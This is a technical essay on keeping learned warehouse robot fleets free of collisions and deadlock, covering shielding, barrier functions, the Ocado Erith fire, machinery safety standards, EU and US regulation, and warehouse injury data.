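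Vyaltsev and colleagues show how easily planning and collision avoidance can merge into one layer. When they tested LC-MAPF on three small robots in a model maze, the robots' ordinary navigation software treated the other robots as obstacles and steered around them, which disrupted the plan. The team therefore removed the other robots from each robot's obstacle map and left collision avoidance to the planner. They also made all the robots finish turning before any moved forward. The trial worked, but it depended on the learned policy, the synchronisation and the position data all being right, with no independent check for other robots. That is acceptable for laboratory robots 17 cm wide, but on a warehouse floor it would make the learned policy responsible for preventing collisions.

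### The fire at Erith

The lower layers have to work because a collision between robots can cause damage beyond the robots themselves. On 16 July 2021, a fire broke out at a warehouse in Erith, south-east London, where the online grocer Ocado runs robots on top of a storage grid. In its *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021), Ocado Group attributes the fire to a collision between three robots.

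London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) records that about 800 staff left the building before the brigade arrived, and that the brigade sent 15 fire engines and around 100 firefighters. The firefighters took more than 13 hours to bring the fire under control. Nobody was hurt. Ocado Group says that the fire damaged less than 1 percent of the grid and that the site was operating again two days later. Bateman (2021) reported in *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders* that customers had orders cancelled.

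The brigade's notice, last updated the next morning, lists the cause as under investigation, so the claim that a collision caused the fire is Ocado's own. The company did not say why the robots collided or how the collision started a fire, so the incident is not evidence for or against learned controllers. It does show that a collision can endanger people even when they are kept off the floor, since 800 people had to evacuate the building after three robots collided.

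## Keeping learned robot fleets free of collisions and deadlock

Learned fleet policies often propose conflicting moves, which another component has to resolve. A safety filter for one robot only has to check a few actions. In a fleet, whether one robot's move is safe depends on what the others do at the same moment, so the filter has to check joint actions. Ten robots with five actions each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions, and there are about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways to arrange the robots on a floor of 100 cells.

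Researchers therefore divide the problem so that each robot, or each small group, checks only its own actions. This is hard to do without losing the safety guarantee or bringing traffic to a halt.

### Computing a shield

A shield is a safety filter for discrete actions. Engineers compute it in advance from a safety rule and a model that lists where each action can lead. Suppose a loaded robot is driving towards a stopped one. Its speed is 0 to 3 cells per step, and it can change its speed by at most 1 before each move. The calculation works backwards from collisions:

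1. Remove every state in which even the hardest braking causes a collision at once. These are speeds 2 and 3 with no free cells ahead, and speed 3 with one free cell.
2. Remove every state in which each choice leads to a collision or to a state already removed. At speed 3 with two free cells, the robot can at best slow to 2. That uses up both cells and leaves it at speed 2 with none.
3. Repeat until nothing changes. In this example, the next pass removes nothing.

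The shield then allows an action only if it leads to a remaining state. At speed 3 with three free cells, the robot could keep its speed for one more step without hitting anything, but the shield allows only braking. For a fleet, the same calculation uses all the robots' positions and joint actions, so it soon becomes too large.

### Dividing the shield among robots

Suppose two robots stand on opposite sides of an empty cell, and each can enter it or wait. Only one of the four combinations is unsafe:

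| | Robot 2 waits | Robot 2 enters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot 1 waits | Safe | Safe |
| Robot 1 enters | Safe | Collision |

A central shield can allow all three safe combinations. Without one, each robot needs its own list of allowed actions, and every combination of listed actions must be safe. If each list contains only actions that are safe whatever the other robot does, both robots have to wait forever.

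Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) solve this with contracts in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Each robot guarantees something about its own behaviour, and the others may rely on that guarantee. If robot 2 guarantees that it will wait, robot 1 can either enter or wait.

Robots may rely on each other's promises in a circle, which could make the argument unsound. The method avoids this by checking the whole contract at once:

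1. The promises together have to imply the fleet's safety rule.
2. The software adds a small monitor for each promise to the model, to track whether the robot has broken it.
3. It runs the backward calculation, but keeps a state only if every robot can have a list of allowed actions such that all combinations lead to remaining states.
4. It accepts the contract if the starting state remains.

All the promises hold at the start, and every allowed combination preserves them for one more step. The robots do not need to communicate while they run, but each must be able to work out its current list from what it observes.

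The software checks many contracts before training. During training, a selection algorithm tries the accepted ones and favours those with the highest team reward. It switches contracts only between episodes, so the guarantee also holds while the robots are learning.

In one test problem, two robots hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs to a goal, and the runner must always have a way back. Independent shields have to keep the runner away from the doors, because a holder might leave its plate. If the holders are guaranteed to stay, the runner can go through.

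In the warehouse test, two robots collect and deliver shelves. An unloaded robot breaks the safety rule if it stays directly in front of a queuing robot that is carrying a requested shelf. Independent shields cannot enforce this rule, because the blocking robot has no move that is safe against everything the carrier might do. Of the 1,369 contracts checked, 16 passed.

The simulator resolves collisions between the robots, so this result is about yielding. Adalat and colleagues present rewards only as learning curves, so it is unclear how many deliveries are lost. None of their six test problems has more than three controlled robots or vehicles.

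### Robots that see only part of the floor

A robot that sees only nearby cells may not know which state the fleet is in. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, give each robot a shield that tracks every state consistent with its observations so far. The shield allows only actions that are safe in all of those states.

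The test used a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles, leaving seven free cells. The robots chose at random among their allowed moves. The cautious shield mostly makes robots wait, while the permissive one allows as many safe moves as the method can find.

| Robots | Shield | Sensing range | Collision | No safe action found | All robots arrived |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | None | – | 72.7% | – | 27.3% |
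| 2 | Cautious | 2 cells | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| 2 | Permissive | 2 cells | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 3 | None | – | 96.9% | – | 3.1% |
| 3 | Permissive | 1 cell | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| 3 | Permissive | 2 cells | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

Both shields prevented every collision, but the cautious one stopped nearly all useful movement. With three robots and short-range sensing, the permissive shield often had no action that was guaranteed to be safe, so a real system would need a fallback then. The tests also counted a collision only when robots entered the same cell, so two robots could still swap places.

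### Barrier functions for pairs of robots

Robots on an open floor have no cells, so engineers use control barrier functions, which limit how fast a system may approach an unsafe state. For robots i and j at positions pᵢ and pⱼ, with minimum distance d, a simple choice is

h = |pᵢ − pⱼ|² − d²

With velocities vᵢ and vⱼ, the barrier condition dh/dt ≥ −αh becomes

2(pᵢ − pⱼ) · (vᵢ − vⱼ) ≥ −αh

The two robots can divide this between them:

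- Robot i keeps 2(pᵢ − pⱼ) · vᵢ ≥ −αh/2.
- Robot j keeps −2(pᵢ − pⱼ) · vⱼ ≥ −αh/2.

Adding the two inequalities gives the full condition. Each robot therefore needs to know where the other one is, but not which velocity it is about to choose. If the robots approach head-on, each may drive at no more than αh divided by four times the distance. With d = 1 metre and α = 1 per second:

| Distance | h | Top approach speed for each robot |
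| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 m | 24 | 1.2 m/s |
| 2 m | 3 | 0.38 m/s |
| 1.2 m | 0.44 | 0.09 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 | 0 |

The split works only if both sides keep to their share of the allowed closing speed. At 2 metres, a manually driven cart approaching at 1.5 m/s is moving at twice the closing speed allowed for the pair, so the robot would have to back away.

Heavy robots cannot change velocity instantly, so for them engineers apply the condition to dh/dt + α₀h, where α₀ is another positive constant. The limit then depends on speed as well as distance. Each neighbour adds another condition, so in a crowd there is sometimes no acceleration within the motor's limits that meets them all.

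### Learning one barrier for a fleet of any size

*GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) replaces the hand-written formula with a graph neural network, which combines information from all of a robot's neighbours, however many there are, into a single value of h. Neighbours near the edge of the sensing range have almost no influence, so h does not jump when a robot enters or leaves the range. A second network chooses the robot's action.

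*Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) justifies this local approach on the grounds that a fleet is safe exactly when every robot's neighbourhood is safe.

The *GCBF+* team trained both networks together on simulated groups of eight robots. In most of its test environments, the team labelled a state as safe only if the current policy would avoid collisions for the next 32 steps, because a robot that has not hit anything may already be going too fast to stop, as in the shield example. When the team cut this period to four steps, more robots collided.

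The networks then controlled up to 1,024 robots without retraining. With 1,024 robots and 128 obstacles, more than 98 percent of robots reached their goals without a collision, so up to 20 robots per run could still have failed. For vehicles with more complicated dynamics, the team reports a success rate of over 55 percent. The team also flew eight small drones that swapped positions.

The team proved that a valid barrier function of this kind keeps a fleet of any size safe, as long as the fleet starts in a safe state and every robot's action meets the condition. The proof does not show that the trained network is a valid barrier function, because training only penalises violations in sampled states. Since some robots collided, the networks cannot have met the proof's conditions throughout the tests. The evidence that the trained system is safe therefore comes from test results, which could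 differ on another floor.

Verifying the network would close this gap. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) addresses verification with the kind of bounds that the leading neural network verifiers use.

The comparisons in *GCBF+* also show a trade-off between safety and progress. A hand-written pairwise barrier with α = 0.1 was about as safe as the learned one, but far fewer robots reached their goals. With α = 1, robots braked too late for their motors to stop them in time and collided more often. With a reinforcement learning method that penalized collisions, nearly all robots reached their goals, but collisions rose sharply as the space became more crowded. The learned barrier was the safest in dense traffic, though fewer of its robots reached their goals, which the team suspects was due to deadlocks.

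### When messages are lost

Robots often plan around each other by exchanging their intended paths. If a message is lost, the planner may drop the constraint that depended on it. *Safety-Filtered Distributed Koopman-MPC* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates planning from safety so that a lost message affects only the plan.

The planner uses model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Its motion model is a Koopman model, which describes the robot with an expanded set of 19 quantities that change almost linearly, making the planning calculation fast. A filter then checks the chosen acceleration, using only the robot's own sensors and the known positions of the shelves.

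The filter runs every 0.12 seconds. For a pair with clearance c beyond the minimum distance and relative speed w (negative when they are approaching), it finds the smallest relative acceleration a that satisfies

c + wt + at²/2 ≥ 0 for every t from 0 to 0.12 seconds

It then adds an allowance for disturbances, and the robots share the total in proportion to what each can deliver.

The team compared four controllers in simulations of eight robots crossing between shelves. It ran ten trials with 5 percent of messages lost and ten with 15 percent.

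| Controller | Trials without a collision | Goals reached | Smallest distance between robots (limit 0.45 m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ORCA, a standard reactive method | 0 of 20 | 160 of 160 | 0.29 m |
| Drive to goal, with filter | 20 of 20 | 120 of 160 | 0.50 m |
| Koopman planner, no filter | 1 of 20 | 160 of 160 | 0.26 m |
| Koopman planner, with filter | 20 of 20 | 160 of 160 | 0.68 m |

The filter prevented the collisions, and the planner got the robots to their goals. But the 20 trials used the same layout and starting positions and differed only in which messages were lost. ORCA and the simple goal controller do not use messages, so each of their results is a single run repeated 20 times.

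The safety proof covers the whole interval between checks, but only if the robots can deliver the required acceleration. The strict condition can also let braking start too late. Suppose two robots have 10 cm of clearance and are closing at 0.5 m/s. They will use up 6 cm in the next interval, so the filter does not require braking. If they keep their speed, the next check will require about 4.3 m/s², including the allowance, but the two robots together can deliver only 3.6 m/s². The controller has a separate target for earlier braking, but the filter can relax it.

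The software therefore checks at every step whether all the strict conditions can be met. In the stress tests, all 20 trials with up to 16 robots were collision-free. With 20 robots in the same space, only two of five trials were, and the check had failed before the robots collided. When position errors reached 5 cm, one of five trials had a collision. The proof also assumes that both robots in a pair use the same measurement of their relative position, which is hard to arrange when each has its own sensors.

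### When no safe action is found

In *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss*, Sun, Xu and Malikopoulos (2026) divide the fleet into four groups, each with its own coordinator. The groups send each other their robots' positions and latest actions, and when messages are lost, a neural network estimates the missing information. Learned policies then propose a joint action for each group.

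Before a group moves, a filter checks its proposed joint action one step ahead. The filter rejects any action that would put two of the group's robots in the same cell, make them swap cells, or move a robot into a cell that a robot from another group could reach in that step. If the proposed action fails, the filter tries changing one robot's action, then two, up to 500 candidates. If none passes, the whole group waits.

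The team tested fleets of 40 to 100 robots with 20 percent of messages lost, running 100 episodes for each fleet size. There were no collisions, and the filter changed between 3.5 and 7.9 percent of the actions. By the 3/N rule, 100 episodes without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3 percent of episodes. The team also tested task completion with 40 and 60 percent of messages lost, but did not publish collision rates for those tests.

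The guarantee against collisions between groups holds only if the network correctly predicts the positions of the other groups' robots. Suppose a robot is in cell 0 and the network predicts that a robot from another group is in cell 3. From cell 3, the other robot could reach cell 2 but not cell 1, so the filter allows the first robot to move into cell 1. If the other robot is actually in cell 2, it can enter cell 1 at the same moment.

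The search can also miss a safe action, because a group of 25 robots has 4,901 candidates with at most two changes, nearly ten times the search limit. If the search finds no safe action, the filter falls back on making the robots wait, without checking whether waiting is safe. Waiting fails the filter's own test when a robot from another group is in a neighbouring cell, because that robot could move into the waiting robot's cell.

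Waiting is still safe if the other group has the waiting robot's position, because that group's filter then keeps its robots out of the cell. If the position message is lost and the prediction is wrong, one of the other group's robots may enter the occupied cell. A fleet can make waiting safe by keeping each robot's cell and braking distance reserved even when a message is missing. Sun and colleagues do not report how often their fleet used the fallback.

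### Two robots in a one-lane aisle

Robots that stop to avoid a collision can end up waiting forever. Suppose two robots meet head-on in an aisle too narrow for passing. Each robot's controller commands it to drive forward, and its safety filter makes the smallest change that prevents a collision, which is to stop. This repeats at every step, so the robots stay stuck. One of them would have to reverse out of the aisle, but neither a goal-seeking controller nor a filter that makes the smallest safe change will command that.

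Engineers distinguish safety, meaning that nothing bad ever happens, from liveness, meaning that something good eventually does. The barrier functions and predictive filters described so far guarantee at most safety. Zhang, Li and colleagues say they leave deadlock avoidance to their planner.

A shield can prevent some deadlocks if the safety rule forbids them. Adalat and colleagues did this for two trains that meet on a single track, and 337 of 4,097 contracts passed the check. In the warehouse aisle, the backward calculation would remove every state in which deadlock is unavoidable, so the shield would keep one robot out until the other had left. But it would still let both robots wait outside forever, so the fleet needs a way to decide which robot goes first.

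### Yielding at a crossing

*A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) builds that decision into the controller. The robots drive along straight corridors that cross in a shared zone. Only one robot may be in the zone at a time, and the zone's size depends on the robots' stopping distances.

A central controller chooses all the accelerations together. It balances each robot's preferred acceleration against a cost set by a yielding matrix, a table with one number for each ordered pair of robots. For two robots with accelerations u₁ and u₂, the part of the cost that decides who yields is

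−b(q₁₂ − q₂₁)(u₁ − u₂)

where b is the strength of the hardest braking, 3.4 m/s² in the tests, and q₁₂ and q₂₁ are the two numbers in the matrix. If q₁₂ is 2 and q₂₁ is 1, this part equals −3.4(u₁ − u₂). It falls when robot 1 accelerates more than robot 2, so robot 1 tends to go first.

The team proved that the fleet stays safe and cannot deadlock, for any number of robots, under several conditions. The main ones are:

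- Whenever all the robots are stopped, each robot's own controller asks to accelerate.
- One robot has priority over each of the others in the yielding matrix.
- The filter's safety margin is larger than the one actually required, because the controller may relax the barrier condition by a limited amount.

The proof defines deadlock as a state in which every robot is stopped, none is about to accelerate and none has cleared the zone. It therefore does not rule out one robot waiting indefinitely while others keep passing.

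In simulations, two robots started 30 metres from the crossing. Robot 1 went first with the numbers above, and swapping the numbers reversed the order. In another run, robot 1 had priority but failed and braked hard 10 metres from the centre. Robot 2, which had been yielding, then went first. Under a fixed order, it would have waited for the failed robot. If robot 1 instead fails inside the zone, robot 2 stops at the edge, which is safe but leaves the crossing blocked.

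The method does not resolve head-on meetings in one-lane aisles. Its robots cannot reverse, so two that meet this way would stay stuck whatever values the matrix contains. The route planner has to prevent such meetings.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Model needed | Communication needed | What is guaranteed | Largest fleet tested | Hardware or simulation | Cost in throughput |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
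| Contract shields (Adalat and colleagues) | Complete finite model | None in operation | The stated rule, at every step | 2 in the warehouse test, 3 overall | Simulation | Shown only as reward curves |
| Local shields (Yang and Yoshida) | Complete finite model | None | No two robots in one cell, unless the shield finds no safe action | 3 | Simulation | Very high for the cautious shield |
| Learned barrier (*GCBF+*) | Motion model for training | Neighbours' positions and motion, sensed or shared | Nothing for the trained network | 1,024 simulated robots, 8 drones | Both | Fewer arrivals in dense traffic |
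| Koopman planner with filter (Zhang, Li and colleagues) | Limits on motion and sensing errors | Planned paths, for planning only | Separation, while the online test passes | 20, with collisions above 16 | Simulation | All goals reached in the main test |
| Group policies with filter (Sun and colleagues) | Grid motion model | Positions and actions between groups | No collision between groups in the next step, if positions are correct and a checked action is found | 100 | Simulation | Not measured separately |
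| Yielding matrix (Rostomyan and colleagues) | Motion and braking model | All robots to a central controller | Separation and no complete standstill, under conditions | 2 | Simulation | Yielding robot slows down |

The guarantees that hold at every step come from tests with two or three robots, and the evidence for the largest fleets is mostly measured results. The only hardware tests used small drones, so they provide little evidence about a loaded warehouse robot's braking distance or wheel slip.

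On a grid with a central coordinator, reserving cells is still a simpler way to prevent collisions. These newer methods are more useful on open floors, which have no cells to reserve, or when robots have to keep working without a central coordinator.

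## Safety standards and machinery law for warehouse robots

Warehouses protect people from robots either by keeping people out of the area where the robots work or by fitting each robot with a sensor that stops it when someone is in its way. Neither method relies on the software that plans the robots' routes. Safety standards and machinery law therefore place few requirements on a neural network that plans routes, but many on one that decides whether a robot should stop.

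### Fences, access procedures and vests

A fence surrounds a closed drive-unit floor. Before anyone goes inside, the control system has to stop the robots in that part of the floor or send them elsewhere. Brad Porter of Amazon Robotics told TechCrunch in 2019 that workers used to mark the cells where they would be, so that the traffic planner could route robots around them. Amazon then introduced a vest that robots can detect from a distance and steer around without anyone marking cells.

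The vest works only if people wear it and its signal reaches the robots. If the transmitter fails, the robots receive no signal, just as they would if the aisle were empty. The vest is therefore a useful addition to fences and access procedures but a poor replacement for them.

Robots on a shared floor usually carry a safety-rated laser scanner, meaning one its manufacturer has designed to a stated limit on dangerous failures. The scanner sweeps a beam across a horizontal plane near the floor and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. If something is inside the protective field, a set area in front of the robot, a separate safety circuit stops the robot, and the route planner cannot override that circuit.

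A scanner cannot distinguish a person from a pallet, so the robot stops for both. The scanner can also miss a load that juts into the aisle above its beam. A camera with a neural network could handle both cases better, which is the main reason to consider a learned model for stopping as well as planning.

### How far a robot travels before it stops

The protective field has to be longer than the robot's stopping distance. If the robot's speed is v, the total delay before it brakes is t, and its braking deceleration is a, then

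stopping distance = vt + v²/(2a)

At 1.5 m/s, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking of 1.5 m/s², the robot travels 0.45 m before the brakes act and 0.75 m while braking. The total is 1.2 m, before any margin for worn brakes or measurement error.

| Case | Before braking | While braking | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.45 m | 0.75 m | 1.20 m |
| 1.5 m/s, heavy load halves the braking | 0.45 m | 1.50 m | 1.95 m |
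| 3 m/s | 0.90 m | 3.00 m | 3.90 m |

Robots therefore switch to a longer protective field as they speed up. The speed measurement that selects the field also has to be reliable, because if it is too low, the field will be too short.

Even a perfect scanner cannot prevent every collision. If a person steps out from behind a shelf 0.8 m ahead of the robot in the first case, the robot travels 0.45 m before it brakes and is still moving at about 1.1 m/s when it reaches the person. To stop in time, it would have to approach the corner at no more than about 1.16 m/s. A person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s also shortens the gap by about 2.1 m during the 1.3 seconds the robot takes to stop.

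### Performance levels and failure rates

Stopping for a person is a safety function, meaning that its failure would immediately increase the risk to people. The machinery standard ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by performance level (PL), and the more general standard IEC 61508 grades them by safety integrity level (SIL). Both limit the rate of dangerous failures, which leave the function unable to work when needed. The rates below are for functions in frequent or continuous use.

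| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Corresponding SIL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | None |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 |

IEC 61508 also has a SIL 4, from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, which machinery does not normally need. Unlike the aviation assurance levels for software, these grades include a numerical failure rate, but engineers must also meet requirements for design, testing and fault detection.

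At the upper limit for PL d, one robot would have a dangerous failure about every 114 years of continuous operation. A fleet of 1,000 robots, each running 20 hours a day, operates for a total of 7.3 million hours a year and could have about seven such failures a year. A failure causes harm only if someone is in the robot's path before the robot or a technician detects the fault.

### Standards for mobile robots

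ISO 3691-4, the international standard for driverless industrial trucks, requires PL d for the function that detects people. The detector must cover the full width of the truck and its load in the direction of travel. It must detect a test cylinder 200 mm in diameter and 600 mm long lying across the path, which roughly represents a person lying on the floor, and an upright test cylinder 70 mm in diameter and 400 mm high, which roughly represents a person's leg.

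The truck must stop before its rigid parts touch a stationary person, but this does not guarantee that it will avoid someone who walks into its path. The standard therefore also covers the site, including how much clearance people need beside a route. It allows trucks in a closed-off zone to run without detecting people, as long as access controls keep people out while the trucks are moving.

In the United States, ANSI/A3 R15.08 covers industrial mobile robots, including those that carry a robotic arm. Part 1 (2020) is for manufacturers, and Part 2 (2023) is for the companies that install robots at a site and combine them into a working system. Testing laboratories can certify robots to UL 3100, a product standard for automated mobile platforms that covers electric shock, fire, batteries and movement.

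### Why a trained network fits these standards badly

The failure rates in the table mainly describe random hardware failures, such as a broken sensor or a worn relay. Engineers know roughly how often such parts fail and can add up the rates. Two independent channels reduce the risk, because both would have to fail together.

Systematic faults, such as programming errors, have no comparable rate. They are present from the start and cause failures whenever the triggering conditions occur. The standards address them during development through written requirements, reviews, coding rules and tests.

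If a frozen network, one that no longer changes, fails to recognise a person kneeling in dark clothing, the fault is systematic, because the network will make the same mistake whenever it receives the same image. But a reviewer cannot find the mistake by reading the weights, and nobody can write a complete requirement for how a person looks in every possible image. A second channel running the same network would also miss the person, and a different network might too if both learned from data with few kneeling people.

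Testing alone is also impractical at these rates. By the 3/N rule, showing a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour with 95 percent confidence takes 3 million hours without such a failure. The test conditions would also have to be representative of the warehouse where the robot will work. IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, and PL d corresponds to SIL 2.

ISO and the IEC addressed these problems in technical report TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report lists obstacles to verification, including the lack of a specification written in advance, limited test coverage, and behaviour that engineers cannot separate into parts. Like the FAA, it warns against models that keep learning in operation.

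The report sorts AI by technology class and by use. Class I technology can meet existing safety standards. Class II cannot meet them fully, but engineers can identify extra methods that would make it acceptable. For Class III, no such methods are known. The usage levels depend on how the AI affects safety:

- At level A, the AI is part of the safety function, like a camera network that stops the robot.
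- At level B, engineers use AI to develop the safety function.
- At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. A route planner that sends robots past people more often makes the scanner act more often.
- At level D, the AI is separate enough to have no effect on the safety function.

A learned route planner above an independent stopping function therefore belongs at level C or D. For level A, the report describes supervision functions that keep a system within safe limits, like the runtime monitors on aircraft.

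TR 5469 gives information but sets no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, will have three parts. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* is to contain requirements, BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* is to give examples. Part 3 was still a committee draft when voting closed on 11 April 2026, so it had further stages to pass before publication.

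### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace the Machinery Directive of 2006 on 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to assess the risks of their machines, meet the essential health and safety requirements, and declare that they have done so. They can show that their machines meet the requirements by following recognised standards or by other means.

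A manufacturer's risk assessment must cover how machines interact when they work together as a coordinated system, as well as any software updates the manufacturer already plans. A company that builds robots for its own warehouses counts as a manufacturer and must comply before it puts them into service. Anyone who later makes an unplanned change must repeat the conformity assessment if the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the machine then needs significant new protective measures. This could apply to retraining a network that detects people.

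*The new Machinery Regulation is published*, a summary by the European agricultural machinery association CEMA, describes a supervisory function for autonomous mobile machinery. This function lets a human supervisor receive information and alerts from the robot, and stop it, restart it or move it to a safe position. The robot also needs a defined working area, with physical borders or obstacle detection to keep its travel safe.

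Most manufacturers can assess their own products, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* summarises six categories of product that always need an outside assessment. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Another is machines with such systems built in.

The assessor is a notified body, an organisation authorised by a government. *Regulierte Intelligenz* (Gorenflos López, 2025), written for the German machinery association VDMA, describes three assessment routes. The notified body can examine a sample of the design, approve the manufacturer's whole quality system, or inspect each machine. Building a safety component into a robot does not by itself require another assessment if the component has already passed one on its own.

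Self-evolving machines must stay within defined limits, record safety-related decisions, and allow people to correct them, according to TÜV AI.Lab's *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026). Manufacturers must prevent uncontrolled changes to settings or rules while the machine is learning.

### Whether a frozen network counts

The law is unclear on whether a network that stops learning before it enters service is "self-evolving". The Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* notes that the term has no official definition. The institute, whose certification arm is a notified body, applies the term to any machine learning software that generalises from data, even if all the training happens before operation. In *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery*, the testing company Intertek also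 considers that models with fixed parameters may count. Both organisations sell related assessment services.

TÜV AI.Lab, a joint venture of German testing companies, takes the opposite view that the AI provisions in machinery law don't cover fully trained systems. It was arguing against removing products from the EU AI Act, and a gap in machinery law strengthened its case.

The European Union's explanatory recitals support both readings. Recital 54 justifies outside assessment by citing dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity. A frozen network still depends on its training data and is as opaque as one that keeps learning. But recital 55 exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and is programmed only to perform certain automated functions. A frozen network cannot learn in operation, though it is doubtful that anyone "programmed" its behaviour in the usual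 sense.

The wording of the categories favours the narrower reading. If every trained model were self-evolving, the law could have referred to machine learning without adding the words "self-evolving behaviour". The purpose given in recital 54, however, favours the wider reading. Gorenflos López points out that there are many gradations between the two extremes in recital 55 and suggests that official guidance might clarify them.

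That guidance is late. In April 2026, the EU's Machinery Expert Group (2026) planned to approve its guide chapter by chapter. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the group approved four chapters on 5 November, none of them on AI. The editors still had not fully approved the draft on AI safety functions, and the section on autonomous mobile machines was unfinished. The guide will not be legally binding, so a court could still decide differently. Until the guidance is available, a manufacturer whose robots use a frozen network to stop for people would be prudent to plan for an outside assessment.

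### How the AI Act changed in 2026

Whether a frozen network counts as self-evolving also affects how the AI Act applies. In draft guidelines, the European Commission says that AI in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component of the product or the product itself, and if the law requires an outside assessment of that product. If a frozen network is not self-evolving, it will usually fail the second condition and avoid the high-risk requirements too.

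The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It delayed the AI Act's high-risk requirements for AI in products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Most of the Act's requirements will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

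The new requirements will have to reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, training data, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They will also cover quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that manufacturers should in principle avoid two separate assessments of the same AI system. Until the Machinery Regulation has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards to show that they meet the AI requirements.

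KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, says that the machinery change came at short notice and had long been disputed. TÜV AI.Lab warned in March that moving product sectors out of the AI Act could leave them without AI rules for five to ten years. The final law moved only machinery and gave the Commission a deadline, so any gap should be much shorter if the Commission meets it. The Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements will apply from January 2027 either way.

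The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety function. An AI system now performs one only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that only automates work or improves performance does not qualify, which would normally exclude a model that plans routes or forecasts congestion.

But a component also counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. A route planner is unlikely to meet this test if the robots have a stop function that works independently of it. If engineers removed that function and relied on the planner to keep robots away from people, the planner could become a safety component, even if its manufacturer called it a productivity tool.

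### Employer duties in the United States

No US federal agency approves a warehouse robot's safety design before a company uses it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) places duties on employers, and it has no standard specifically for robots. Under the "general duty clause" of the 1970 Occupational Safety and Health Act, employers must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA also has rules on machine guards, industrial trucks, and disconnecting a machine's energy supply before repairs.

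R15.08 is voluntary unless a contract or local rule requires it. OSHA can still cite an industry standard as evidence that employers knew about a hazard and how to reduce it. UL 3100 certification is also generally voluntary, though OSHA's electrical rules require approval of many kinds of equipment, often by a recognised testing laboratory.

An American company can use a neural network to detect people without the outside assessment that European law may require. The company takes on more of the legal risk, because inspectors may examine the system only after a complaint or an injury.

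### Injuries from contact and from the pace of work

The best US evidence on contact with robots comes from reports that employers must send to OSHA when a worker loses an eye, suffers an amputation or is hospitalized. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) found 77 robot accidents across all industries in the reports from 2015 to 2022. Mobile robots were involved in 23 of them and caused 27 injuries, mostly broken legs and feet. The other 54 involved stationary robots.

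These numbers are small, but they leave out less serious injuries and many workplaces under state safety agencies. The study also lacked data on robot operating hours, so it cannot give an accident rate. Deaths show a similar pattern. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths, 83 percent of which involved stationary robots.

Most evidence about strain on workers comes from Amazon. A robot that brings shelves to a worker removes much of the walking, but the worker may then lift, reach and twist more often each hour. In *How Amazon hid its safety crisis*, Evans (2020) analysed the company's internal records for the news organisation Reveal. From 2016 to 2019, the rate of serious injuries was more than 50 percent higher in warehouses with robots than in those without. Amazon disputed Reveal's interpretation of the records.

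In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran found that robotic fulfilment centres had about 40 percent fewer severe injuries but 77 percent more non-severe ones. The difference from Reveal's result may be partly due to definitions. Reveal counted an injury as serious if it led to time off or lighter duties, which would include many strains that a stricter definition leaves out.

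Neither comparison shows that robots hit people more often, because the injury totals combine collisions with strains, falls and all other injuries. Robotic warehouses also differ from others in size, products and staffing, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the robots.

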